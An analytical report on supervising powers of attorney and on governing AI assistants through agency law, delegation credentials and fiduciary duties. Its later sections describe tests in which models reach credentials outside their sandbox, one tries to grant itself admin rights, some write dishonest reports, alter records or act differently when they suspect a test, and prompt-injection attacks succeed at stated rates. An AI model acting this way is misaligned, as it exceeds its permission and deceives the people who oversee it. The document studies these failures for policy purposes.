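That 82% includes problems that the investigation itself solved, so the cases were not all false alarms. In one example, a care home had served an eviction notice on a resident because nobody was paying her fees. Her agents had taken nothing from her, but they were overwhelmed by the decision whether to sell her house or defer the payment against its value. The Office and the local authority helped them to choose, the debt was cleared and she kept her place at the home.

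In a much worse case, a local authority reported that agents were neglecting a man's care and making large gifts with his money. The agents failed to give the Office any accounts, but the banks had their own records, so the Office could get evidence without the agents' cooperation. The man turned out to be in debt, and neglect had left him with injuries serious enough to involve the police. The court revoked both of his powers of attorney and appointed a professional deputy.

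The Office is hiring investigators, testing AI tools to reduce their paperwork, and changing which concerns justify a full investigation. If care home fees are unpaid, it now first notifies the agents and asks them to act. That seems sensible after a case like the eviction, where a long inquiry would mostly have delayed the payment. It also means the number of investigations depends partly on the Office's policy. In 2025 to 2026 it accepted fewer cases than the year before, although people raised many more concerns.

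### Yearly reports from deputies, none from most agents

Every deputy must send the Office an annual report on the decisions they made and how they managed the person's money, but agents file no routine accounts. The rules differ because a principal picks her own agent while she has capacity, whereas a court imposes a deputy on someone who may have had no say.

The Office of the Public Guardian received deputies' reports an average of 31 working days after the reporting period ended, within its target of 40. It took an average of 22 working days to review them, against a target of 15. The Office attributed the delay mainly to staffing and a growing caseload. It also commissioned 10,647 visits to deputies, agents and the people they act for, down from 12,388. The person under the deputyship pays for this supervision through an initial fee and a yearly fee.

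There were 64,456 deputyships at the end of the year, so the register held about 165 powers of attorney for each one. Even if only a tenth of those powers were in use, requiring yearly accounts from the agents would mean about 16 times as many reports for an office that is already behind. This gives some support to Whitton's case against routine court accounts. It also suggests that the difficulty with an AI assistant would be reviewing its accounts. Software could write a complete account of its transactions every night for almost nothing, but somebody would still have to read it and know what the principal wanted in order to spot a wrong payment.

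The Office's figures also do not show that yearly reports prevent abuse. Testing this would require comparing deputies with similar agents who file no reports, but the two groups differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to be reliable. Deputies act for people who have already lost capacity, while many registered powers belong to people who still run their own affairs. Some deputies are solicitors or local authorities, and most agents are presumably relatives. At most, one can say that the Office has a reason to ask questions within a couple of months if a deputy stops reporting, but gets no signal if an agent stops keeping records.

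### How often agents abuse their powers

Nobody knows how common abuse is. The 13,183 concerns amount to about one for every 800 powers on the English register, and the court cases to fewer than one for every 25,000, but both figures are nearly useless as measures of abuse. The first is slightly too high because some concerns were about deputies. A much bigger problem is that the register includes powers nobody has used yet, and one person may have two powers, as the man with the neglectful agents did. A useful rate would require knowing how many agents are actually handling someone's money, which registration does not show.

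The complaint count is just as incomplete. The Office can investigate only where the principal lacks capacity, and its oversight ends when she dies, so a daughter who discovers after the funeral that her brother emptied their mother's account has to go elsewhere. While the principal is alive, somebody has to notice the abuse before they can report it, and that is least likely when she is isolated.

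American figures are worse, because in most states nobody knows how many powers of attorney exist. Most lawyers in the survey that Whitton reported put misuse at 1% or less. On the English register, 1% would be about 106,000 powers, but fewer than 400 investigations led to court action in a year. Both figures could be right, since the lawyers were thinking of misuse at any time and most misuse never reaches a court, but neither is strong evidence of how common misuse is.

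Abuse is also hard to define. A large gift to a relative may be theft or an old family habit, and bank statements alone are not enough to tell which. Counting every unusual gift as abuse would overstate the problem, and counting only convictions would greatly understate it.

Officials could get a better estimate by picking 500 powers of attorney at random from those in active use, asking each agent for a year's accounts, and interviewing the principals who can still answer. The sample would miss some kinds of abuse and would not give a precise rate, but it could distinguish a problem affecting 1% of principals from one affecting 5%. The main drawback would be the intrusion on the privacy of 500 families, most of whom have probably done nothing wrong.

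## Proposals to apply agency and fiduciary law to AI assistants

An official who suspects a representative payee of theft can demand receipts and remove him. If an AI assistant made the payment, the official would have to work out whom to question, and a penalty might have no effect. Several recent proposals address these problems by adapting the rules for human agents. Some would change the law, and others the credentials that software presents to a bank or website.

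Kolt uses agency law as a guide to designing and regulating AI assistants, without arguing that it already applies to them. The examples come mostly from companies, employment and professional advice, where the principal can usually read an agent's report and dismiss the agent.

### What agency law gets right

Suppose a user tells an assistant to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. She knows less than the provider about what the assistant can do, and she may not be able to tell afterwards whether it did the job well or honestly. Her instruction doesn't cover which sites to use, what to sell or how to advertise. The assistant might also serve someone else's interests, or hand part of the work to other software. Kolt points out that all these problems also arise between people, and that the law has rules for each.

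Some of these rules are hard to apply to AI assistants. An agent must tell the principal facts she would want to know, but researchers cannot yet reliably tell what a language model "knows", or whether its explanation of an action matches how it chose that action. A workable rule would probably have to list the facts an assistant must report, such as every payment, its recipient and any commission.

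The law also expects an agent to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask what the principal meant. Kolt suggests training assistants to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often. Asking matters because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned, an AI system often pushes to an extreme anything its goal leaves out. If Ruth asked only for the lowest heating bill, an assistant could turn the heating off in January. But each question takes up some of the time she hoped to save.

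### Why the usual controls may fail

Penalties do not deter a program, and Kolt argues that rewards do not motivate one either, quoting the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey: "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could program an assistant to value its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Rewards also would not fix the many failures that come from a lack of competence.

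This argument is convincing about the program but much less so about the provider, because a fine could persuade a company to test the next version more carefully. Kolt's liability proposals depend on companies responding this way. However, the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers facing liability might discard their logs, or split a system into parts so that nobody appears responsible for the whole.

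Monitoring has different weaknesses. People often delegate work they lack the skill to do, so they can't easily check it either. An assistant can act faster than anyone can follow, and some of its decisions, such as how to run a shop, have no clear right answer. A second AI system could monitor the first, but Kolt notes that it might have the same flaws and that people might trust the two systems too much. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to act on it.

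These difficulties are greatest for open-ended tasks. Ruth's electricity bill has a known recipient and a usual amount, so a simple program, less capable than the assistant, could hold any payment to a new recipient or any bill more than 20% above last month's. The difficulties return if Ruth asks the assistant to find her a better supplier, because someone then has to judge its choice. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to give assistants narrow tasks than to give up on monitoring.

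A principal can also dismiss a bad agent. Kolt warns that shutting down software could be disruptive if important work depends on it, or difficult if the software can resist. A household assistant should be easier to shut down, because Ruth's bank can cancel its access token without relying on the software, though this doesn't recover money that has already left her account.

### Visibility, liability and wider interests

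Since the usual controls may fail, Kolt proposes other ways to govern AI assistants. One is to make their activity more visible by using identifiers that show when software is acting, logging what it did, and giving outside auditors access to the underlying models.

To assign liability, Kolt would ask which company was best able to prevent the harm and which has the means to repair it. Simply copying agency law could encourage companies to supervise their software less, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. But under the Restatement, principals are also liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and a similar rule for providers would remove much of the incentive to reduce supervision.

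Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, so a specialised assistant might have to meet a higher standard of care than a general one doing the same job. Kolt worries that large companies would then avoid specialised products and leave them to firms with less money to spend on safety. Regulators could reduce this risk by basing the standard on the task a company advertises its assistant for. A general assistant sold as a way to manage an elderly parent's bills would have to meet the same standard as a product built only for that.

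Someone like Ruth would find Kolt's remaining proposal harder to accept. Kolt wants assistants to promote a wider range of interests rather than show "single-minded loyalty" to the user, because a perfectly loyal assistant might harm other people. Kolt leaves open whether these might include the provider's commercial interests. Including them would give a provider an excuse for almost anything. Human agents already work under a safer rule, which requires them to serve the principal without breaking the law for her. Tom may neither defraud the insurer to help Ruth nor give up part of her claim because he thinks the insurer deserves the money.

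### Credentials that name the user and the assistant

A bank that receives a request through a saved login may not know whether Ruth or her software sent it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would show who is acting and for whom. These credentials build on the standards behind today's access tokens and on identity services such as Google's, which confirm to other websites who a user is.

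| Credential | What it contains | Who stands behind it | What a bank can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's identity token | Information about the user | The identity service, which signs it | The service has confirmed who she is |
| Assistant's identity token | An identifier and, optionally, the assistant's abilities and limits | The assistant's owner, who holds the secret keys | The request comes from software that the user has registered with the identity service |
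| Delegation token | Permitted actions, an expiry date and a way to check for cancellation | The user, who signs it | This user authorized this assistant, and the request is within the limits |

Suppose Ruth signs a delegation token that lets an assistant pay household suppliers up to $500 at a time until the end of December. The token refers to both identity tokens, so the bank would notice if a thief used it with a different assistant. The bank checks the signatures, the date and the amount before it pays. The token can also include the address of a log where the bank records what the assistant did.

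Few people could write such limits as rules that a bank's computers can enforce. South and colleagues propose letting Ruth write them in ordinary English, having a language model translate them into strict rules, and asking her to approve the result. They recommend relying mainly on limiting which resources the assistant can use, such as one bank account or one folder, because ordinary software can enforce these limits even if someone tricks the assistant. A limit on tasks, such as "only pay sensible bills", is much harder to enforce.

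The paper acknowledges that users may miss errors in the translation, and that people who get too many approval requests start agreeing to all of them. Whitton had the same worry about the nine pages of statutory powers behind a short power of attorney. Identity services could also learn a lot about their users by tracking where each assistant goes.

Even so, these credentials would improve on much of what happens now. Because Ruth set the minimum price for her car in a private note to Tom, the buyer could rely on Tom's apparent authority to sell for less. The bank could see a limit in a delegation token, so it could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the permission was wider. South and colleagues also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid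 the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. Checking a delegation token could become such a procedure.

An assistant can act unwisely or disloyally with a valid credential. Suppose it moves Ruth to an electricity supplier that costs her $200 more a year, because the supplier pays the assistant's provider a commission. Every signature is genuine, and every payment is under $500 and goes to a household supplier. The bank has no reason to refuse the payments, and the log will record them as authorized.

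The signature also proves only that someone used Ruth's key. A nephew who helps her with her phone could have pressed "approve" himself, or talked her into it. England and Wales require an independent certificate for a lasting power of attorney. A similar certificate would be far too much trouble for a token that lets software read a calendar, but it might be worth requiring for a token that controls someone's savings.

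### A right to use software in one's own account

Good credentials are of little use if a website refuses all automated visitors. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a user may do through software what she may already do by hand. Their answer is a limited right for the user with four features:

- **Revocable:** she can withdraw the permission.
- **Identity-preserving:** the assistant acts as her representative, and the account stays hers.
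- **Limited in scope:** the assistant can do only what she has authorized and what the account already lets her do.
- **Specific in mode:** the right covers how she uses the account, and gives her no new claim to the website's data or systems.

If a website decides which AI assistants can use it, it can keep out dangerous software, but it can also keep out useful software that threatens its advertising or its own assistant. Suppose a provider spends $60 making an assistant work with a shop's website, which creates $100 of value. Once the provider has spent the money, the shop can threaten to block the assistant unless the shop gets $50 of that value. The provider would then lose $10, so a provider who expects this will not spend the $60. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

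If the user decides, the hold-up problem shrinks, but careless software may harm other people. An assistant that summarises Ruth's group chats also reads messages from friends who never agreed to it. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer certification. A website could not refuse a certified assistant merely because it is automated, but it could refuse an uncertified one or suspend a certified one that broke the rules.

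Zhang and Xu support this with an economic model and simulations. In one simulation based loosely on online shopping, deadweight loss, the value that a poor arrangement wastes, was 20.2% when the website decided and 9.6% with certification. Certification beat both alternatives in 13 of 14 versions of the model. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so the percentages are not estimates for any real market. However, the hold-up problem appeared in all 14 versions, and some form of it seems likely in practice.

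The model provides little evidence on whether certification would protect Ruth from the provider. In the shopping simulation, the gain from extra investment was about 75 times the direct gain from lower risk. The model also puts the user and the provider on the same side, bargaining with the website, and the harms it considers fall mainly on the website and third parties. It does not account for a provider that takes a secret commission at its user's expense.

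The practical suggestions are more useful to Ruth. Permission to compare prices would not include permission to buy, and large or irreversible steps would need separate confirmation. When Ruth withdrew her permission, her credentials would stop working and any pending task would stop, even if it came from another conversation. The provider would have to accept responsibility for anything its assistant did beyond what she had permitted, and might have to carry insurance or a bond, as nonprofit payees that charge fees already must.

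Zhang and Xu consider who should certify AI assistants. Websites know their own systems but may want to exclude competitors, and governments may be too slow. Zhang and Xu think independent auditors under public supervision would suit cases where the website competes with the assistant's provider.

The proposal resembles section 120 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which requires a bank to accept a notarised document unless it has a good reason to refuse. But Zhang and Xu's examples of good reasons, such as excessive traffic or a privacy breach, do not include a suspicion that someone is exploiting the user. The Act lets a bank refuse for that reason if it reports its suspicion, and any law based on their proposal should do the same.

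They also say that delegation is valid only with the account holder's "continuing authorization". If Ruth loses capacity, she can no longer give it, so her assistant's authority might lapse, as a human agent's did before states created durable powers of attorney. A durable delegation right could prevent this, but someone else would then need the power to revoke the delegation.

### Passing authority from one assistant to another

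An AI assistant might delegate some of its work. AutoGPT, an early example, could create other assistants to handle parts of a task. Kolt explains that under agency law, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach her. Similarly, under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent may delegate authority only if the power of attorney expressly allows it.

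Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, concentrate on how much authority passes along. Their principle is that authority must narrow each time someone hands it on. They list several kinds of limit, which a user could combine:

- the actions or records that the permission covers
- conditions, such as use only inside an office network
- an expiry time
- the number of times assistants may pass the authority on
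- approval by several people, such as two of Ruth's three children.

They also allow full delegation with no limits, which would be like handing over every key in the house.

Under their system, an assistant can open a file only while a chain of permissions leads back to a person who may open it herself and the assistant is working in the area where the file belongs. In their example, Bob lets an assistant act for him for one hour. It can read an engineering folder because Bob can and because it has an active session in the engineering area. It loses access when the hour ends.

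The system checks the whole chain of delegation at every request, so if Ruth removed the first link, every assistant further down that depended on it would lose access too. This is an advantage over ordinary tokens, whose contents stay fixed once issued. With human agents, Ruth might have to find and notify each one.

It can be hard to decide which of two permissions is narrower. Access to a subfolder is clearly narrower than access to the folder that contains it. But if Ruth lets an assistant "arrange my care", it isn't obvious whether permission to choose a carer is narrower than permission to pay one. Ibrahim and Li leave such rankings to each field. They also assume a central controller that all the assistants can reach. A large company could set one up for its staff, but Ruth's bank, pharmacy and email company share no such system.

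South and colleagues suggest a partial solution for assistants that belong to different organisations. The assistant that receives a task translates the limits into strict rules for its own system, such as read-only access to two columns of a payments record. The user or the assistant that sent the task approves these rules before the work starts and gets a record of the work afterwards. Approval by the sending assistant is weaker than approval by the user, because that assistant may have misunderstood the limits.

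Narrowing each permission also does not limit the total. Suppose an assistant with a $500 limit asks three others to buy things for Ruth and gives each a $400 limit. Each new limit is below $500, but together the three could spend $1,200. Only a running total kept at the bank, or wherever the money leaves her account, would prevent this. A simpler default would be to forbid the assistant from passing on its authority unless Ruth allows it, which is closer to what the law requires of Tom.

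### Should providers owe a fiduciary duty?

All these credentials limit what an assistant can do, but they don't require anyone to use the assistant's remaining power for Ruth's benefit. A fiduciary duty would, and the obvious party to owe it is the provider, which can pay damages and change its product.

Kolt argues that users need a duty of loyalty because they may not know that a conflict of interest exists and cannot write instructions that cover every way an assistant might act against them. Ruth never told Tom to refuse presents from the insurer, because the law already required him to. Her assistant's provider might similarly act against her by using her private messages to write advertisements or train a new model. Kolt mentions several ways to turn loyalty into rules, including duties to disclose conflicts and keep information confidential.

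Kolt also adapts an idea from the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, which is to presume disloyalty unless there is evidence against it. If this applied to providers, the provider that moved Ruth to an expensive electricity supplier would have to show how the switch benefited her. That seems fair, since the provider has the logs and knows about the commission.

*Agents Aren't Agents* objects that the comparison with human agents misleads consumers. People who hear software called an agent may assume it owes them loyalty, but software cannot owe duties, and the provider may have used its terms of service to avoid most of its own. The paper's hypothetical example is LitAI, a literary agency whose software sends new writers' books to publishers and favours those that have partnerships with LitAI. If LitAI owed the writers a full duty of loyalty, it would have to give up its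 secret profits and compensate the writers. But its terms might permit the practice, cap damages and require private arbitration. California licenses talent agencies and forbids them to split fees with employers, but no equivalent law covers most of the work AI assistants do, such as managing email.

Supporters of a duty can answer that lawmakers should stop providers from waiving it. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act already prevents waiver of good faith and a few other duties of human agents. Under agency law, a principal should also know the relevant facts before she consents to disloyalty, and few people learn them by clicking through terms of service. *Agents Aren't Agents* replies that fighting such terms in court is expensive and the outcome uncertain. That is true under current law, and it is a good argument for making the duties mandatory.

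The paper's other main objection is that an AI assistant cannot be loyal to one person. The company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the product's developer and the user all shape what it does, and the developer's safety rules override the user's wishes. Without those rules, the assistant might carry out illegal orders. In one example, a seller wants to hide a crack in a house from buyers. A human estate agent refuses because she could lose her licence, while software with no safety rules writes a false description.

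An estate agent who refuses to commit fraud for a client is not disloyal, because loyalty never required her to commit it. Nor is it a breach of loyalty for software to refuse a request because of a safety rule. The worrying rules are those that earn the provider money at the user's expense. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that outsiders often can't tell a commercial rule from a safety rule or a malfunction. This is probably the best objection to relying on loyalty alone, and it is also a reason to require providers to keep logs and to hold missing logs against them.

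The two sides are closer than they first appear. *Agents Aren't Agents* accepts that if anyone is the legal agent, it must be the provider, which would then be fully responsible for what its software does. It prefers regulation written for AI to an extension of agency law. A few specific duties would probably help Ruth more than a general fiduciary duty: to take no undisclosed commissions, to use her data for no other purposes, and to provide records when she or someone protecting her asks. A general duty would cover tricks that lawmakers had not thought of, but she might need a lawyer to enforce it.

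A duty of loyalty would also not cover honest mistakes. An assistant may report that a payment went through when it failed, leaving Ruth with a late fee although nobody tried to profit from her. A duty of care could cover this, especially if the standard depended on what the provider advertises. An employer can sometimes avoid liability because an employee was pursuing his own purposes, but software rarely has purposes of its own, so *Agents Aren't Agents* leans towards the stricter rule of holding the provider responsible for all the software's deviations. This rule would be simple for users, but providers might raise their prices or refuse customers who seem likely to need help.

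Providers could still try to shift blame to users by asking them to approve each action. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that this can make a harmful result look like the user's own decision. This is most dangerous for someone like Ruth after a mild stroke, who may press "approve" because the figures confuse her. Her approval should count for little if she could not understand what she was approving, but the provider often could not know that.

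## Tests of AI assistants and of the people who supervise them

Proposals for credentials and fiduciary duties rest partly on guesses about how assistants and the people supervising them behave. A $500 limit on a token matters most if assistants tend to overstep their instructions, and Ruth's approval protects her only if she reads a request before approving it. Since 2025, researchers and providers have measured both kinds of behaviour, mostly in software development, where an assistant edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Companies that sell the assistants ran or paid for many of the tests. Software development is also unlike paying bills, so applying the results to Ruth's bank account takes some judgement.

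### Staying within the permission given

Programmers often run an assistant in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. A sandbox limits an assistant in roughly the way a token's scope does, and it can also turn out wider than intended. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, tests what a model does when that happens. Siren gives the model a routine job inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something just outside that would help it finish the job.

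Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that Anthropic built more than 1,700 scenarios from 26 weakened sandboxes and ran six Claude models on them without the safeguards that released products have. The bait was a credential, a file or something resembling an internet service. The scenarios added pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. No instruction permitted the model to leave the sandbox.

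The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the three in the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted "misaligned use" only where no reasonable reading of the task allowed it, which is close to the legal test for actual authority. The lower figures are reassuring, but reaching outside is not harmless in itself. If Tom searched Ruth's desk for her insurance number, she might object even if he took nothing.

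Anthropic's separate escape test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, showed the same improvement. Mythos 5 used credentials or other material from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 shares an underlying model with the broadly available Fable 5.2, so its result matters to ordinary users.

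These rates apply only to situations that tempt the assistant. An assistant that faced one such temptation a week and gave in 3.1% of the time would do so once or twice a year, but nobody knows how often a household assistant would face one. The boundary at home is also often weaker than a sandbox. For example, an assistant with a saved login can open every message in Ruth's mailbox without having to get past any barrier.

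The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models reached outside their sandbox. When Anthropic told them what kind of sandbox they were in and listed six rules about its boundary, every model became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. One rule was to stop and say so if the task needed something the model had not been given. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points, while removing broad instructions lowered it by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. These broad instructions put the model in general charge of its machine, or asked for a thorough search and a list of everything it had looked at.

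A broad power of attorney gives an agent legal powers that the principal may not want, and broad wording seems to encourage overreach in software too. Ruth would probably do better with "pay the gas, electricity and phone bills from this account, and tell me if you need anything else" than with "deal with my bills however you think best". Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting a weakness in the sandbox, which reduced how often they reached outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. With the reporting tool, the written rules and an automatic check on each action, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Ruth's bank should still enforce her limits through the token's scope, because even these models sometimes ignored a plain rule.

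OpenAI tested a related problem: what a model does when a task is very hard or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and the GPT-6 Astra model in none. Households fairly often give assistants impossible tasks, such as paying a bill from an account that is short of money. The assistant should then stop and tell Ruth, and not move money from her savings unless she has allowed that.

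Both companies' models improved greatly from one version to the next, so a test result can go out of date when a provider changes the model behind a product.

Milder overreach also happens in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude Code, its coding assistant, for read-only access to billing records. The assistant tried to create a role with full administrative control of the account, but a separate checking program stopped it. This is like asking to see a bank statement and being given the power to close the account. Anthropic's models overreached most seriously in exercises where they had orders to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic thinks overreach that serious is unlikely in ordinary use, which seems right, but the assistant in the billing case had no such orders.

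### Instructions planted by strangers

An assistant that never oversteps on its own can still follow instructions that a stranger has put in text it reads, which is called prompt injection. Published success rates for these attacks vary widely with the model, the number of attempts and the way the assistant works. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a later model, and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives a figure that OpenAI published in October. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Anthropic's coding assistant with OpenAI's.

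| Source | Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Coding assistant with automatic checks | None in 720 attempts |
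| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding assistant with automatic review | 5.83% of 720 attempts |
| Cross | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own test of instructions in outside content | 2.87% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Only Trajectory Labs compared two companies' products directly. Its results need some care because it developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser tools, which lacked safeguards found in the companies' browser products. OpenAI changed its automatic review soon afterwards.

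The zero success rate for attacks is also less certain than 720 trials would suggest, because Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If repeats of the same scenario usually turn out alike, the result is closer to that of 72 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in another 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, which is further evidence that the improvement is real.

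For a household, an attacker's success rate after many attempts probably matters more than the rate after one, because anyone who knows Ruth's email address can easily write to her 200 times. Against Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 17.8% on a single attempt to 78.6% after 200. It would have passed 99% within 25 attempts if the attempts had been independent, but messages that fail often fail for the same reason.

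A fraudster can also send one message to many people. Without the automatic checks, an average of 0.09% of attacks on the three Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test succeeded. At that rate, one planted message to each of a million users would succeed about 900 times. Real attackers may be less skilled than professional testers, or may find a method that the testers missed.

These tests can show that one model resists known attacks better than another, but not how likely Ruth is to lose money, because that also depends on how many attackers try and what the token allows. A fair comparison with Tom would require knowing how often people fall for similar frauds, since people pay forged invoices too.

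### Whose interests a shopping assistant serves

Loyalty is harder to test than obedience because most purchases have no single right answer. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how features of a shop's listings change an assistant's choice. An item's position on the page had a strong effect, even though position is no evidence of quality, and different models favoured different positions. A "Sponsored" label made the models less likely to choose an item, and an "Overall Pick" label made them much more likely to. The models responded to prices, ratings and reviews in the expected directions, but by widely varying amounts.

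A sensible agent might well discount a paid placement. Trust in the "Overall Pick" label is more worrying, because the shop awards it and may have its own reasons for pushing a product. An assistant that picks a kettle because of its position on the page is careless. None of this behaviour seems to be a deliberate attempt to serve someone else, so a duty of care would fit the problem better than a duty of loyalty.

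Sellers can exploit this carelessness. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* predicts that they will keep rewriting their listings to suit whichever models are buying. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites other experiments in which assistants responded less than people do to pictures and emotional appeals, and more to structured data that software can read. A seller trying to manipulate Ruth's assistant might therefore change product data that she never sees. Her purchases could also change when her provider updates the model, even if her request stays the same.

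The experiment can show that irrelevant features sway the choice, but not how much worse off Ruth would be, since the kettle in the favoured position may be perfectly good.

An assistant that advises can also steer its user. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this on people choosing an eBook from a real catalogue, some with an AI shopping assistant and some with an ordinary search page. In some versions, the researchers told the assistant to promote certain books. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments of this kind with 2,012 participants, in which the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. Participants picked sponsored books far more often when an assistant argued for them than when a search page gave them a better position.

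The researchers also offered participants a choice between keeping the book and taking $1, to see whether persuasion had left them with books they did not want. They found no significant difference between the groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but sponsorship was assigned at random, so the promoted books were no worse on average than the others. Companies do not choose what to promote at random. If an electricity supplier pays a commission and recovers it through higher prices, users who are persuaded to choose that supplier bear the cost. An eBook is also a small purchase. With a larger one, such as a stairlift, people may resist persuasion more, or they may rely on the assistant more because they know less about the product.

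Some steering happens before the user sees any options. *Generative AI Advertising* gives the example of an assistant that searches one travel site rather than another. Every price it reports may be accurate, but the traveller sees only what that site sells. *Selective Elicitation* examines a less visible method, the choice of questions. An assistant might ask Ruth how soon she wants a stairlift and never ask what she can afford. The paper tests this only with simulated shoppers, so it shows how such steering could work but not whether it works on people. A human supporter such as Ruth's daughter can influence a decision in the same way, but she affects only one family, while an assistant can affect many.

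The company that builds a product usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often followed system prompts instructing it to assert claims it knew to be false. This is the most direct evidence that a company's instructions can override a user's interest in the truth. How far the model would go in a shopping product depends on what the company writes in the prompt.

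A regulator could fairly easily test whether commissions influence a shopping assistant. It could give the product the same hundred shopping tasks with and without a commission at stake, and compare the prices and options shown. *Selective Elicitation* mentions work by Wadi and Ma, who have already varied the party an assistant shops for. The regulator would need access to the product's hidden instructions to be sure that it had removed the commission.

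### Accounts that an assistant writes about itself

Payees and deputies must account for what they spent. The obvious equivalent for an assistant is to write a report, so the report's honesty matters a great deal. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) takes its figures from the system card, the document a provider publishes about its tests of a new model. In a test of how models summarised their own coding work, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. At Fable 5's rate, a nightly report on Ruth's accounts would be dishonest about once every three weeks. That rate may not apply, because a list of payments is simpler than a programming job and leaves less room for vague claims of success.

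Newer models are not always more honest. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic found less honest under pressure, came out after Fable 5. A report can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true.

Suppose an assistant tries to pay Ruth's gas bill, finds the supplier's website down, and reports that it has dealt with this month's bills. A false claim about a specific payment would be fairly easy to catch, since the bank has its own record. An omission is harder to catch because a payment that never happened doesn't appear on the statement. Somebody has to know that the gas bill was due and notice that the payment is missing. A simple program could do this by comparing payments with a list of regular bills, provided it got the payment data from the bank and not from the assistant.

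Anthropic has published case studies of failures that go beyond omission, in which models altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic was looking for concrete examples of such behaviour that developers could then measure, so the studies show that it can occur but not how often. A household assistant with permission to edit files could in principle change the records later used to check it.

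Officials can check what a payee or an agent tells them against receipts and bank records. An assistant's reports need a similar outside check, even if the model is usually honest in them. The bank should keep its log where the assistant cannot edit it.

### Models that suspect a test

Most of these results depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use, but models can increasingly tell that they may be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic ran the model through simulated conversations, and an investigator used tools that partly reveal a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it chose to do.

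Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair, because a model that becomes slightly more polite when it suspects a test is a much smaller problem than one that stops taking credentials.

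OpenAI's models raise the same difficulty. The AI news publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it wrote out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

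Mythos 5.2 used outside material far less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox tests, but this improvement is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 also recognised tests more often than other recent models. It may have become more careful, better at spotting tests, or both. Suspecting a test could also make a model less careful, if it treats the possible victims as imaginary. Anthropic checked this in one of the cyberattack exercises by changing the transcript to make the situation look more real, and Mythos 5 still attacked.

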